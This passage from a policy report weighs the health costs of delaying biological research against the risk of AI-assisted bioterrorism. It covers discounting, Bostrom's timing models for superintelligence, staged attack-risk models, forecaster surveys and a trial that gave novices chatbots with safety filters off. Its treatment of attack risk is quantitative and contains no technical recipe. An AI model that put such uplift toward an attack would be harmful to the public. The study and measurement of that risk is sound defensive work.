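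value of remaining life = sum of (chance of being alive that year × value of the year × discount for waiting).

A treatment's value is the amount it adds to this sum. If a drug raises a 60-year-old's chance of being alive in each of the next ten years by one percentage point, it adds 0.1 expected life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, without discounting, that is worth $10,000. For a million such people, the drug is worth $10 billion.

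Murphy and Topel calculated that a permanent 1% reduction in US cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans. That total overstates the cost of a delay, because a year's delay loses only one year of a benefit that then continues indefinitely. If the yearly benefit is constant and people discount future benefits at 3% a year, one year of it is worth about $15 billion. A six-month delay therefore costs about $7.5 billion, which is still a large amount for a 1% reduction in deaths from one disease.

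The money value of a delay also depends on patients' incomes. Richer people can pay more to reduce the same risk, so delaying a cancer drug for Americans may appear to cost more than delaying a vaccine that would save many more people in poor countries. QALYs avoid this problem because they count the same wherever the patient lives.

### A month of COVID-19 vaccination

Delay was probably most expensive during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja et al., 2021) starts with an International Monetary Fund estimate that the pandemic would cost the world economy $12 trillion over two years, or $500 billion a month. It doubles this to $1 trillion a month to include lost health and schooling. It calls the figure conservative because one estimate of the total harm to the United States was more than five times the country's lost output.

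The team then estimated how the benefit of vaccination would change with the number of courses that manufacturers could make in a year.

| Annual capacity (billion courses) | Global benefit over two years | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.5 trillion | 66.0 |
| 2 | $15.0 trillion | 33.7 |
| 3 | $17.4 trillion | 23.0 |
| 4 | $18.8 trillion | 17.6 |
| 5 | $19.7 trillion | 14.4 |

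Going from three billion courses to four would bring the 70% mark forward by 5.4 months and add $1.4 trillion, or about $260 billion for each month gained. The other steps in the table give between $140 billion and $280 billion a month. All are well below the $1 trillion of monthly harm, because vaccinating health workers and old people first prevents much of the death and illness long before a campaign reaches everyone. Counting a full $1 trillion for every month of slower vaccination would therefore overstate the cost several times.

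Market prices, by contrast, understate the value of speed. In early 2021, the capacity to make one more vaccine course a year was worth $989 if it came into use in April and $576 if it came into use in July, while governments were paying manufacturers $6 to $40 a course. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* that drug companies are unlikely to have a private incentive to build at the scale and speed that would be best for society. The price a company would pay for faster access to a design tool is therefore a poor guide to what the world would lose without it.

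Regulators moved faster in this case too, and *Peltzman Revisited* attributes unprecedented net benefits to the faster approval of vaccines in 2020. But approval was only one source of delay. Companies normally build factories after trials succeed, so mass vaccination starts at least six months after approval. Governments shortened this wait by paying for manufacturing capacity before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

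### Research as protection against natural pandemics

The cost of slowing vaccine research depends partly on how many deaths to expect from natural pandemics. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) simulated the coming year 100,000 times, varying how often outbreaks began, how they spread and how governments responded. Across these simulations, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year.

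Almost no year would be close to that average. About half of the simulated outbreaks killed only 120 people on average, while the 1.4% that killed more than 50 million accounted for 68% of all deaths. In the model, the chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people is 4.2% in any one year and 66% over 25 years.

In an earlier paper, *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) put expected deaths from influenza pandemics at 720,000 a year and the total loss at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. The comparable influenza figure from Madhav and colleagues is 1.6 million deaths a year. The gap suggests how uncertain both estimates are, because the average depends mostly on rare, enormous pandemics, which have few historical precedents. Most of Madhav's team worked at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and much of their model is proprietary,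 so outsiders cannot easily check it. But they left out bacteria, insect-borne diseases and unknown viruses, so the true number could be higher.

Even the lower estimate makes delays to pandemic defences expensive. Suppose a restriction prevents 100 expected deaths a year from misuse, but also delays a vaccine-design tool by six months. If natural pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year on average and the tool would prevent a share *s* of those deaths, the delay costs

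0.5 × 2,500,000 × *s* expected deaths.

This reaches 100 when *s* is 0.008%, so a tool that prevented one natural pandemic death in 12,500 would cancel a year of the restriction's benefit. With the lower estimate of 720,000 deaths, the tool would have to prevent about one in 3,600. Nobody can measure a tool's contribution that precisely. A restriction that exempted vaccine developers also might not delay the tool at all.

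The harm from a delay also depends on which pathogens the restriction covers. Madhav and colleagues expect viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola to kill about 26,000 people a year on average, a small fraction of the toll from influenza and new coronaviruses. Delaying defensive work on influenza would therefore usually lead to far more deaths than delaying the same work on Ebola by as long. But influenza and coronaviruses spread easily between people, which makes them obvious candidates for strict controls.

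### From a delayed tool to a delayed treatment

The approval and vaccine studies cover products that were nearly ready for patients, whereas researchers use a biological design tool much earlier, to propose a molecule. A laboratory then makes the molecule and tests it in cells and animals. Next, a company runs trials in people, a regulator reviews the results, and doctors gradually begin to prescribe the treatment. The process often takes more than ten years, and only about one in ten candidates that enter human trials reaches the market.

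If each stage began as soon as the previous one ended, losing six months at the design stage would delay treatments by six months. A queue between stages can reduce that delay. For example, a laboratory that tests ten designs a month and has 60 waiting could keep testing for six months if its designers lost their software. Patients may not be affected unless the missing designs would have been better than those already waiting.

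Such queues seem to be common. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

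Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, but losing AI would not reduce discoveries by a sixth. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he was surprised by how much of the saved time goes into checking AI output. Nearly half of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking, and the share is highest in health and life sciences, where checking can require a laboratory experiment. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, also warn that speeding up some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain slow. They found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. A restriction on biological tools would hardly affect these uses.

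The survey is only rough evidence about design tools because it relies on scientists' own estimates of time saved, covers all fields and mixes chatbots with specialised models. Hall points out that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Google, which sells AI, led the study, though it would have little reason to exaggerate the growing backlogs.

The queues of designs waiting to be tested may also shrink. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders, and several groups are trying to speed it up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AI systems that search health records for patients suited to clinical trials. This could ease the shortage of volunteers that slows many trials. Animal experiments are harder to automate, and Codreanu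 expects clinical testing to need people in at least the short and medium term. If testing does become faster, laboratories will run out of waiting designs sooner, and a delay at the design stage will harm patients more than it does now.

Some delays grow before a treatment reaches patients. Projects often go through several rounds of design and testing, so a rule that adds six weeks to each of four rounds delays a project by almost six months. A small delay can also make a trial start too late to produce a result. By the time developers had Zika vaccines ready for large trials, the epidemic had faded and there were too few infections to show whether the vaccines worked.

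A good design tool can also reduce a testing backlog. Suppose a team needs five working proteins, and its laboratory can test 100 designs a month. If 1% of designs work, this takes five months. If a better tool raises the success rate to 10%, it takes about two weeks. Taking the tool away would add four and a half months of testing, which is already the bottleneck. Backlogs are therefore a reason to expect small losses from restricting a tool that mainly generates more ideas, but large losses from restricting one that picks out the ideas most likely to work.

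COVID-19 vaccines show that the effect of a delay depends on which research is delayed and when. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it in December. Faster design software could have saved two days at most. The company could work so quickly because researchers studying related coronaviruses had already learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Patients would not have noticed if that research had been six months late in 2017, but if it had still been unfinished in January 2020, the first vaccines might have been less effective or arrived later.

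Because uptake, the last stage, is gradual, people often underestimate how many treatments a delay prevents. Suppose the number of patients a new treatment reaches each year rises steadily for a decade, then levels off at 10,000. A six-month delay shifts the whole curve, so fewer patients are treated each year until use levels off. The total loss is half a year at the full rate, or 5,000 treatments. Counting only the patients the treatment would have reached in its first six months gives about 125.

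### Does every day of delay cost a fixed number of lives?

Campaigners for faster research sometimes estimate how many people will die for each day a treatment is delayed. They divide the number of lives the treatment will save in a year by 365. For a treatment that will save 10,000 lives a year, this gives about 27 deaths a day, or 5,000 for a six-month delay.

The sum is reasonable for an effective treatment that is ready for patients and has no good alternative. For a delay at the design stage, it needs two more factors:

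expected lives lost = length of delay × share of the delay that reaches patients × chance that the treatment succeeds × lives saved per year.

The last term should count only lives that the next best treatment would not have saved. If 40% of a six-month delay reaches patients and the treatment has a one in ten chance of success, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 200 lives. If missed trials and repeated approvals instead delay patients by one and a half times the original six months, the expected loss is 750. Both figures are invented, but they show that the slogan can be wrong by a factor of seven to 25 even when its estimate of the treatment's benefit is right.

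The cost of a day's delay can change during an emergency, even for the same product. Castillo and colleagues estimated that having all three billion courses of capacity ready in January 2021, instead of half in January and half in April, would have been worth $1.3 trillion, or about $290 billion a month for each billion courses. Bringing a further billion courses forward from July to April would have been worth $413 billion, or about $140 billion a month, which is about half as much.

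A daily figure is even less informative for pandemic defences. A 4.2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people implies about a 2% chance that one will begin in any given six months. A six-month delay to a vaccine tool will therefore usually cause no pandemic deaths, but if such a pandemic begins before the tool arrives, the delay could cause thousands of deaths a day.

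## Discounting benefits and harms that arrive at different times

A restriction on a biological design tool might delay a drug that was 15 years away from patients and also prevent an attack that could have come next year. To compare effects so far apart in time, analysts use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce a future benefit or harm to compare it with one today. The reduced figure is its present value:

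present value = V ÷ (1 + r)^t,

where V is the value on arrival, r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until then. At 3%, a benefit worth $1 million in ten years has a present value of about $744,000. For fractions of a year it is easier to multiply V by e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At low rates the two versions give almost the same answer.

### Benefits that shift and benefits that shrink

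Suppose a benefit with a present value of V arrives T years late but is otherwise unchanged. Its present value falls to V × e^(−rT), so the delay costs

V(1 − e^(−rT)).

At 3%, half a year's delay costs 1 − e^(−0.015), or about 1.5% of the benefit.

Often the end date stays where it was. A drug is useful until something better replaces it, and if a rival's better drug will arrive in ten years regardless, a delay of half a year cuts ten years of use to nine and a half. That is a loss of 5% without discounting. At 3% it is 5.7%, because the lost months are the earliest ones and count the most. For a steady benefit that would have lasted L years, the formula is

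share lost = (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (1 − e^(−rL)).

| Years of use before a replacement arrives | Share lost to a six-month delay, at 3% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 20 | 3.3% |
| No replacement | 1.5% |

The 1.5% and 5.7% figures differ because of how later patients are counted. Suppose a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year for ten years. If the end date is fixed, a six-month delay costs 5,000 lives. If the whole ten-year period shifts by six months, the same 5,000 people die at the start, but the treatment saves another 5,000 in the extra six months at the end. The 1.5% is small because the calculation offsets the early deaths with the lives saved at the end, leaving only the discount for saving people later.

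A delay in basic research usually shifts its benefits later. If a protein structure comes out six months late, the drugs that depend on it tend to be late too, as do later improvements on those drugs. The lag of about a year that Williams could not rule out for the Celera genes would be a delay of this kind. Benefits are more likely to have a fixed end date when a product's usefulness depends on outside events, as with a vaccine against one variant of a virus. The end date is also fixed for AI models that their developers soon replace, although access to the replacement would limit the damage.

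An abandoned project loses all its value. At a 3% discount rate, that equals the combined loss from 67 similar projects whose benefits all arrive six months later, or from 17 that lose six months of a ten-year period of benefits. In the invented example of 40 projects under a strict rule, the 12 delayed projects would together lose the value of 0.2 to 0.7 of a project, compared with six for the abandoned projects.

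But the 100% figure assumes that nobody else ever makes the discovery. If another laboratory makes it ten years later and all the follow-on work is delayed by the same ten years, the loss is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. An analyst with limited time should therefore find out which projects would end, and who else might do them, before worrying about the exact discount rate.

### Where discount rates come from

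People are impatient, they expect to be richer later, and they cannot be sure that a promised benefit will arrive. The British Treasury's rate includes all three considerations. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that the Treasury commissioned, give the formula behind the rate it used for more than 20 years:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%.

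Here δ is impatience, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person. The multiplier μ describes how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. When μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. L allows for catastrophes and other events that could wipe out a project's benefits.

Each part of the discount rate is open to dispute. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* recommends setting δ, the preference for present generations over future ones, to zero because it is hard to justify morally. The wealth term fits money better than health, since a year of life is not worth less to someone with a higher income. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes adds that people cannot save or trade health as they do money, and that many would accept slightly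 worse health now to be healthier when older.

An analyst who counts the chance of an epidemic as a harm, and also uses a discount rate that includes the chance of a catastrophe, may count the same danger twice. There are still reasons to discount for an unpredictable future, but the analyst should say which dangers the rate covers.

Freeman and Groom updated the formula with slower growth and a higher μ. They also deducted 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of a severe economic slump, because a safe benefit is worth more if people turn out to be much poorer than expected. This gave 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidance. They then added one percentage point because a typical public project brings the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least.

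The government adopted the resulting 3% as its general rate in the October 2026 budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

Britain has used a separate discount rate of 1.5% for health, which is the old 3.5% rate without the wealth term. Freeman and Groom would discount health at 3%, like everything else, but let its monetary value grow by a default of about 2% a year, leaving an effective rate of about 1%. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, normally uses a higher rate and allows 1.5% only for treatments with large, lasting benefits. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* identified 14 appraisals since 2007 that considered the lower rate. Only four met the conditions, and most of these concerned children or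 extremely rare diseases.

Other governments have chosen different discount rates. The European Commission for many years recommended 4% for assessing new EU laws. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget set a main rate of 2% in 2023, but President Trump ordered that guidance withdrawn in 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, which asks agencies to show results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximates the rate at which savers trade present spending for future spending, and the 7% rate estimates what private investment earns before tax.

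### A treatment 15 years away

Suppose a new treatment will be worth $1 billion when it reaches patients in 15 years, and a restriction delays the whole benefit by six months.

| Discount rate | Where governments have used it | Value today | Cost today of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | UK, health | $800 million | $5.9 million |
| 2% | US, 2023 guidance | $743 million | $7.3 million |
| 3% | UK general rate; lower US rate | $642 million | $9.4 million |
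| 4% | European Commission, for many years | $555 million | $10.8 million |
| 7% | Higher US rate | $362 million | $12.1 million |

If the restriction ends the project, the loss is the treatment's entire present value, which is more than twice as large at a 1.5% discount rate as at 7%. If the restriction only delays the project, the loss is larger at 7%. A higher rate lowers the treatment's present value but raises the share of it lost with each month of waiting, and for a treatment 15 years away the second effect is larger. The loss from a short delay is roughly V × r × T × e^(−rt), where V is the treatment's value on arrival, r is the discount rate, T is the length of the delay and t is the time until the treatment was due. This loss is greatest when r equals 1 ÷ t, or 6.7% for a treatment 15 years away. A high rate therefore makes a restriction look less harmful when it ends a project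 or when a fixed end date cuts the benefits short, but not when it only delays them.

High discount rates also favour whichever side has the earlier effects. Much of the benefit of biological research is a decade or more away, whereas someone could misuse a published tool soon. If a restriction prevents harm in two years but loses a treatment that would have arrived in 15, QALYs from the two count equally at a rate of zero. At 3%, each QALY saved by preventing the harm counts as much as 1.5 QALYs from the treatment, and at 7% as much as 2.4.

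Freeman and Groom also propose a special discount rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance, meaning measures that help mainly when society is in serious trouble. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. A restriction that prevents a catastrophic epidemic seems to qualify. If an averted catastrophe and an ordinary treatment are both 15 years away, discounting the first at 1.5% and the second at 3% gives the averted catastrophe about 25% more weight. But a tool for designing pandemic vaccines is also useful in a disaster, so an analyst who uses the low rate for the restriction should also use it for the vaccine benefits lost because of the restriction.

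Freeman and Groom want one fixed discount rate for each kind of project, with no testing of alternatives. This makes sense for a finance ministry that has to rank hospital and railway projects consistently. But the effects of restricting an AI tool cross borders, and no single government has the authority to set the rate for all of them, so showing the result at several rates is more informative.

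### When a restriction only delays the danger

Many restrictions will work only for a limited time, because other developers will eventually build tools as good as the restricted one and some will publish the weights. Such a restriction delays both the danger and the research.

Suppose that open access would lead to one attack, causing harm with a present value of H. A restriction delays the attack by T years, and defences that arrive in the meantime would prevent a share *p* of the harm. The delay is then worth

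H × [1 − (1 − p) × e^(−rT)].

At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, a two-year delay with no new defences is worth 3% of H, because the attack still happens and does the same damage two years later. If new defences would prevent half of the harm, the delay is worth 51% of H, and if they would prevent nine tenths, it is worth 90%. For a one-off attack, nearly all the value of delay comes from what people do with the time, such as improving the screening of DNA orders or preparing vaccines for the most likely viral families.

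The calculation is different if the danger is a continuing yearly risk. If open access causes 100 expected deaths a year because new people with bad intentions keep appearing, two years of restriction prevent 200 expected deaths, whatever happens afterwards. That is a fifth of the total if a defence will end the danger in ten years, and all of it if the defence will arrive in two. If no defence is expected, 200 is small compared with the number of deaths expected after the restriction ends, because the risk then continues indefinitely.

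The right model depends on the attackers. A state programme can wait two years for a better tool. A lone attacker may lose interest in that time, or the police may catch him, so a delay can prevent some attacks even without new technology.

A restriction can also delay defences. If it postpones dangerous access by two years and an effective vaccine by six months, the period of exposure between the two shrinks by 18 months rather than 24. If it postpones both by two years, the exposure starts later but lasts just as long. Exempting defensive research is therefore valuable even if few laboratories qualify, because it keeps defences on schedule while the restriction delays dangerous access.

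### Extinction and the people who do not exist yet

The choice of discount rate also involves a moral question about whose lives count. *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, begins with an argument for haste. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, vast numbers of people could live there, and each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives even on his most cautious estimate. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

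Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If each of the next billion years is equally valuable, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of at least 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million reduction would justify a delay of 1,000 years, far longer than any biosecurity rule would delay a drug.

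This result depends heavily on the discount rate. At a constant 3%, delaying the whole future by four months cancels out a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk, because almost everything after a few centuries has a present value close to zero. Bostrom says his conclusion could hold under some discounting, but it would not hold at the rates governments use for ordinary projects. Supporters of the argument see this as a reason not to apply those rates to future lives. A critic can reply that a method relies too heavily on guesses about the distant future if it counts a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk as worth more than 1,000 years of medicine.

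Even people who accept the argument can't apply it directly to every biological risk, because humanity would survive an epidemic that killed 10 million people. The analyst needs the change in the probability of extinction or permanent collapse, which is smaller and harder to estimate than the change in the probability of an epidemic.

A person-affecting view holds that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills people, not because it prevents future people from being born. Bostrom points out that any policy with large effects changes who is born, so it rarely makes a particular future person better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

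In 2003 he estimated that extinction would cost each living person about 40 years, which put it in the same broad range as poverty and disease. With a population of eight billion, lowering the risk by one in a million would save

8,000,000,000 × 40 ÷ 1,000,000 = 320,000 life-years.

That is still much more than the 1,800 QALYs that patients were expected to lose each year under the hypothetical restriction in the first example. A reduction of about six in a billion would match that loss. The two views therefore often agree about a modest restriction, provided that it lowers the risk of extinction. They disagree when a delay is long or the delayed technology would save very many people, because patients who die waiting gain nothing from treatments given to people born later.

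Bostrom returned to that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper concerns AI far more capable than humans, not biological design tools, and it considers only the interests of existing people. He compares launching such a system to risky surgery on a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal. If people have 40 years left on average without it, and would have about 1,400 with it because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, then launching it raises average life expectancy as long as

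(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97%.

Waiting can still be better if the technology is becoming safer. In Bostrom's model about 2.5% of people die each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5% of its current level. Suppose the risk of killing everyone is now 20%. If a year of safety work would cut that to 17%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 83%, a relative gain of 3.75%, and waiting saves lives. If the work would only cut the risk to 19%, the gain is 1.25%, and more people die waiting than the extra safety saves.

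The best delay in the model is usually no more than a few years. It is short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly, and when safety improves very fast, because most of the danger soon disappears. A discount rate of 3% makes the best delay longer, because the centuries of extra life come much later than the risk of dying at launch. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten the delay instead. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he often favours quick development followed by a short pause before release.

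One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepted that the calculation was technically correct but thought it had almost no relevance to policy, because it assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The critic also expected people to quote it as a general case for going faster. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and had isolated it because it may be one part of a more plausible view. People alive today also care about their children and about humanity's survival, which a count of their own life-years leaves out.

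The tolerance for risk in the model comes from the size of the gain, 1,400 years of life, which no biological design tool offers. If a tool raised average remaining life from 40 years to 40.1, a gain of about five weeks, the same inequality would justify at most a 0.25% chance of killing everyone. That limit assumes no weight on future generations, and giving them any weight would lower it.

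## Estimating the probability and size of a biological catastrophe

To compare a delayed treatment with a prevented epidemic, an analyst needs to know how likely the epidemic is and how many people it would kill. No known attack has caused an epidemic that killed millions, so analysts cannot take either number directly from history. They instead extrapolate from smaller attacks, multiply the probabilities that an attack would succeed at each stage, or ask forecasters.

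### Extrapolating from past attacks

Recorded biological attacks are infrequent and seldom kill anyone. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters were fatal, killing five people. States have done more damage. Histories of biological warfare record 18 cases of use or possible use of biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, including a Japanese attack in China that led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

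Getting from these events to millions of deaths requires an assumption about how the number of attacks falls as they become deadlier. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the toll makes an event less likely by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons the factor is about three, which gives

chance that an attack kills at least x people = x^(−0.5).

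For 10 million deaths this is about 1 in 3,200. With one attack a year, it is also the yearly chance.

One attack a year is roughly the rate of all recorded incidents, including those that hurt nobody. If the formula describes only attacks that kill at least one person, the rate should be closer to one every 40 years, and the chance of 10 million deaths drops to about 1 in 130,000 a year. The average toll is even less certain, because it depends on how many people the largest possible attack could kill. At one attack a year, the formula gives about 6,300 expected deaths a year if no attack can kill more than 10 million people, and about 179,000 if an attack could kill everyone alive.

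Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that historical models leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. This is a serious gap when deciding whether to restrict an AI tool, because all recorded attacks took place without one and cannot be used to estimate how much it would add to the risk.

### Multiplying the stages of an attack

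A staged model can show where a new technology would change the risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built one for attacks by "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It multiplies six quantities:

people with the education and money × share who could make a virus × share whom nobody would stop × share who would try in a given year × chance that a release causes an epidemic × deaths in that epidemic.

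Education statistics are a good guide to the first quantity, and natural epidemics are a good guide to the last. The others depend much more on judgement, and Righetti based his on past terrorism, interviews and a survey. He estimated that about 89,000 people worldwide could currently carry out such an attack, and that the chance of someone doing so is about 1% a year. He estimated that a release would have a one in five chance of killing at least 10,000 people, his threshold for an epidemic.

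He then considered a future AI system that raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus by 10 percentage points and gives competent help with planning. The table shows his results and those of 11 reviewers, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without the AI system | With it, before any safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
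| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Reviewers: deaths a year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely than trained biologists to try to cause one. He values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion.

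The estimate depends heavily on motive. If graduates' success in the laboratory rises to 10% and nothing else changes, the model gives fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. If, in addition, one graduate in a million tries each year, it gives more than 100,000. Righetti assumed that AI help would double graduates' willingness to try, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. There is hardly any evidence on the size of this effect.

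The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). They read a draft containing Righetti's numbers before giving their own, so their agreement with him is weaker support than independent agreement would be. They also disagreed with each other enough that, on several inputs, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's.

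### Medians, means and expected deaths

Righetti assumes 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off. Multiplying that by 1.05% gives about 26,000 deaths a year, not 14,000. The mismatch comes from mixing two kinds of average.

If someone thinks the yearly risk of an epidemic is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, the median, or middle value, is 0.1%. The mean is 0.37%, almost four times as high, because the largest value adds much more to the total than the other two. In estimates of catastrophic risk, the mean is nearly always higher than the median, because the risk cannot be below zero but can be many times higher than the best guess.

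Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each of which picked a value for every input from its plausible range and multiplied the values together. The 14,000 is the median result, but the 2.5 million is closer to a mean, since Righetti describes it as a "range mean" between 100,000 and 10 million deaths. Most of his inputs follow a lognormal distribution, in which a value is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. If the middle 90% of such a distribution runs from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million. His published results imply a median of about 1.3 million, and 1.05% of that is close to 14,000.

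The 26,000 is not the mean either, because the 1.05% is a median. If the simulated death tolls are roughly lognormal, their 90% ranges imply a mean of about 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year without the AI system and 60,000 to 80,000 with it. The increase is then 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year, about four to six times Righetti's figure.

The larger number is the mean, so it is the right one to compare with the expected loss of research, but it is also less reliable. Much of it comes from the few simulations in which almost every input is near its worst value, and those results depend on the shape of the curve the analyst chose. Even 80,000 deaths a year would be only about 3% of the toll that Madhav and colleagues expect from natural respiratory pandemics.

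The severity of the epidemic raises the same problem. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. An analyst who leaves out the worst cases as too speculative may therefore leave out most of the expected harm.

### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can consider evidence that does not fit into a formula. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters in 2025. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

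The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers. These figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's, which cover only lone attackers but include epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths.

Experts also thought that safeguards would work well. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept model weights closed and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk. The 0.4% estimate does not show how much of the reduction would come from restricting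 the models and how much from DNA screening, which would not affect research done on computers.

Most participants expected AI to need until after 2030 to match the top virologists. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the yearly risk was already rising toward 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed forecasters again, after August 2025, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The participants had probably treated the test as a sign of broader practical ability, but a high score turned out to indicate less of that ability than they had assumed.

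### A laboratory trial and what forecasters made of it

Active Site, a nonprofit, tested that link in the summer of 2025 with a team that included Righetti. The study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading chatbots with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

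Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Chatbot users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group) and tended to get further through each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

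So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In its main comparison, the upper end of the 95% range was a 2.62-fold increase in the success rate. That would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 17%, a gain of just over 10 percentage points, which is about what Righetti's scenario requires. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 chatbots had reached his threshold, but does not rule it out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because models and their users were both improving.

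A later study of the participants' chats supports this warning. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the chatbots often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice and may therefore provide some of the help that was missing in 2025, but only another trial could show whether novices would finish more of the work.

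The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their median predictions with the outcome.

| | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
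| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

All the groups expected chatbots to help much more than they actually did. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who do a task every day forget how hard it is to learn. With groups this small, the differences between them could be due to chance.

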